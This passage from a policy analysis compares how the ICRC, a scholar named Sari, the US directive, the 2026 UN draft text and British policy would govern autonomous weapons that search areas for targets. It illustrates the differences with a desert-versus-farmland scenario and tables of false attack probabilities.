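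The ICRC could reply that people can decide in advance that anything able to trigger the weapon at a given place and time is a lawful target, which leaves no legal judgment to the machine. This reply works only if no civilian objects in the area resemble targets. If some do, whether a civilian vehicle is hit depends on the software's false report rate, and no earlier human decision covers that vehicle. The proposal to keep these weapons away from civilians therefore makes the ICRC's position consistent, and without it Sari's objection would succeed.

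The ICRC and Sari come closer on whether a human must check the target, which matters a great deal for area search. The ICRC does not accept the lack of a data link as an excuse for not checking if the attacker could feasibly have chosen another weapon that allowed the check. Sari also requires a human check where it is feasible and more reliable, but he leaves more room for military reasons to outweigh it.

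### Ten minutes over desert and farmland

Scenarios are a good way to find out where such positions really differ. The UN's disarmament research institute has prepared a field manual of scenarios for air, land and sea, with questions about legal compliance for each (UNIDIR, 2026).

In this example, a commander sends the weapon that Schulz simulated to look for a launcher for ten minutes. It scans 51 square kilometres in that time and recognises half the launchers in that area. The table uses the earlier search formulas and assumes one look-alike per 100 square kilometres in the desert and two per square kilometre in the farming district. The software mistakes 1 per cent of look-alikes for launchers in the first two columns and 0.01 per cent in the third.

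| | Empty desert | Farming district | Farming district, far better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected look-alikes | 0.5 | 103 | 103 |
| False attack probability if the launcher is there | 0.4% | 51% | 0.8% |
| False attack probability if it has left | 0.5% | 64% | 1.0% |
| Share of attacks that hit the launcher, if it is certainly there | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| Same share, if there is a 10% chance that it is there | 91% | 5% | 83% |

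In the desert, all three positions can lead to approval. The commander can judge the harm in advance because no bystanders are near any possible target. Under Sari's approach, the software completes verification when it finds the launcher, and it is right about 99 times in 100 if the intelligence is good. The attack can meet all the ICRC's limits on target type, area, duration and civilian presence, although the ICRC might still reject the weapon if its target profile came from machine learning. The ICRC would also want supervision or a self-destruct mechanism.

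However, the desert must be empty. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can drive nearly seven kilometres into the search area during those ten minutes, and herders may not appear on any map. If old intelligence leaves only a 10 per cent chance that the launcher is there, about one attack in 11 would hit something else. That rate would meet the Norwegian standard but might not count as reasonable certainty.

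In the farming district with ordinary software, all three positions forbid the launch. Most attacks would hit the wrong object, so the weapon fails even a standard of "more likely than not". The ICRC gives almost this case as an example of an indiscriminate attack, in which someone activates a weapon against troop carriers when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. Judging the area in advance would not make the launch permissible, because the commander would foresee the attacks on wrong objects.

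The short flight does little to protect the farmers, because the weapon is fast. With the same swath, a munition flying at 30 metres a second would scan 11 square kilometres in ten minutes, and its false attack probability would be 19 per cent if the launcher had left. A time limit restricts a search only when combined with a limit on speed or area. It is more useful for limiting changes in who is present, since fewer people will arrive in ten minutes than in three hours.

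The positions differ in the third column. If the launcher is there, the software is now right 98 per cent of the time, which may well be as good as a hurried crew. Sari could allow the search if a human check wasn't feasible and the weapon avoided attacks near houses. With farmhouses as dense as in the earlier example, about two-thirds of the ground would remain open to attack. The ICRC would still refuse because civilians live there. It would be rejecting a weapon that makes few mistakes, but the 98 per cent figure comes from tests and a count of look-alikes, either of which could be wrong in a new district.

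The ICRC's position also presents a difficulty in the desert, because a duty to make sure that every possible strike is lawful sounds absolute, and no weapon has a false attack probability of zero. Elsewhere in the same paper, the ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects. Neither the ICRC nor Sari says what probability of error would be reasonable.

### The American directive

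The 2023 edition of US Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed to complete their attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

Under the directive, the weapon may not follow a launcher out of the search area without approval, and it has to stop if jamming prevents it from requesting approval. But the directive lets the commander decide how large the area is. A search of 5,000 square kilometres for three hours would satisfy this requirement as long as the commander intended it, although the law of war would still apply.

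A weapon for area search also needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Reviewers could examine a weapon's false report rate, but the directive sets no maximum for it.

These rules may already be out of date. The deadline for the rewrite that President Trump ordered has passed, and it is not publicly clear whether a new version is in force. In July, Just Security argued that the definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. The Pentagon is also building an organisation around such weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it, according to Vincent (2026)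 in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### The UN text of June 2026

The chair of the UN expert group revises its draft, known as the rolling text, after each round of talks. The version of 5 June 2026, which Sari analyses, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. It excludes any system for which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets".

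A strike on the launcher in the photograph is therefore outside the definition, and a search of the district for any launcher is inside it. The words "group of targets" could cause trouble. States added them between March and June, and they leave the same gap as the American definitions, which a lawyer could use to argue that the Zaporizhzhia drone was not an autonomous weapon. (The duties in Article 57 would apply to the attack anyway.)

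Some delegations worry about a second gap in the definition. It covers only systems that identify, select and engage targets by themselves, so a weapon could fall outside it if a person approves every target without really looking. Sari thinks this concern is valid and proposes dropping "identify" and defining selection broadly, to cover everything from finding an object to choosing it.

The draft requires weapons that meet its definition to be used in accordance with the laws of war and with an appropriate level of human judgement and control. That level depends on the context and the weapon, and need not mean constant direct control. One sub-paragraph calls for "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean either that a person must be accountable for the assessment or that a person must make it. The first meaning fits his view and the second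 fits the ICRC's, which may be why both sides could accept the wording.

The 2025 draft listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. In a working paper on the group's later draft report, the ICRC called the text a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but recommended that it also ban targeting people and limit targets to objects that are military by nature.

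### What states decided in November 2026

The decision fell to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group works. Travers (2026) reports in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that the conference met in Geneva from 16 November. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Løvold reports that Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States therefore agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Its legal status remains open, and states might still adopt it as a binding protocol at a later meeting. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026)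 reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called the result an "empty agreement". That is a little harsh, since states can still build on the agreed elements. But even if the group finishes on time, no new rule will bind anyone for at least two years, and Russia and Ukraine are already testing drones that choose their own targets.

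### British policy

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and its military manual applies the duty to take precautions to anyone with discretion over an attack, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers. Since 2022 the Ministry of Defence has opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement appropriate to the context. People may be involved by supervising the system in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. British policy could therefore allow an area search with a fixed boundary, depending on how strict the limits were.

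In 2018 Britain told the UN group that the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, detects targets using parameters people set, but can't both detect and select them by its own reasoning. If that is the test, a weapon that searches a district for objects matching a fixed target profile might not count as selecting its targets either.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises Britain's plans for autonomous targeting as of November 2026. He is concerned about human control, civilian casualties and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. A ministry that doesn't record whom its attacks hurt cannot check whether a weapon that searches for its own targets makes wrong attacks at the same rate as in its tests.

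### Named limits and missing numbers

The texts differ in what they limit. In the table, the ICRC row describes a proposal, and the UN row describes the list in the 2025 draft.

| | Area and duration | Target type | Civilian presence | Maximum for location error or false attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | No specific limit | Military objectives only | Expected harm must not be excessive | None |
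| US directive, 2023 | Whatever the commander and operator intend | No general restriction | No separate limit | None |
| UN draft, 2025 | Limits, without figures | Limits, without a list of targets | Not among the listed limits | None |
| ICRC proposal | Limits, without figures | Objects that are military by nature, never people | Only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | None |
| British policy | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | None |

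Military doctrine does give numbers for target location error. NATO tells its staffs to set standards for it before they look for targets, and the US Army's sample standards allow an error of 100 metres for a rocket launcher. These standards determine when a report is accurate enough to act on, but they don't limit how far a weapon may search when a report is less accurate.

A treaty might leave out numbers because the harm from a wrong attack varies from place to place and states would be reluctant to reveal how often their weapons make mistakes. But without numbers, a commander who accepts a 1 per cent chance of a wrong attack and one who accepts 20 per cent can both claim to have set limits on area and duration, although the second would let the weapon search far more ground.
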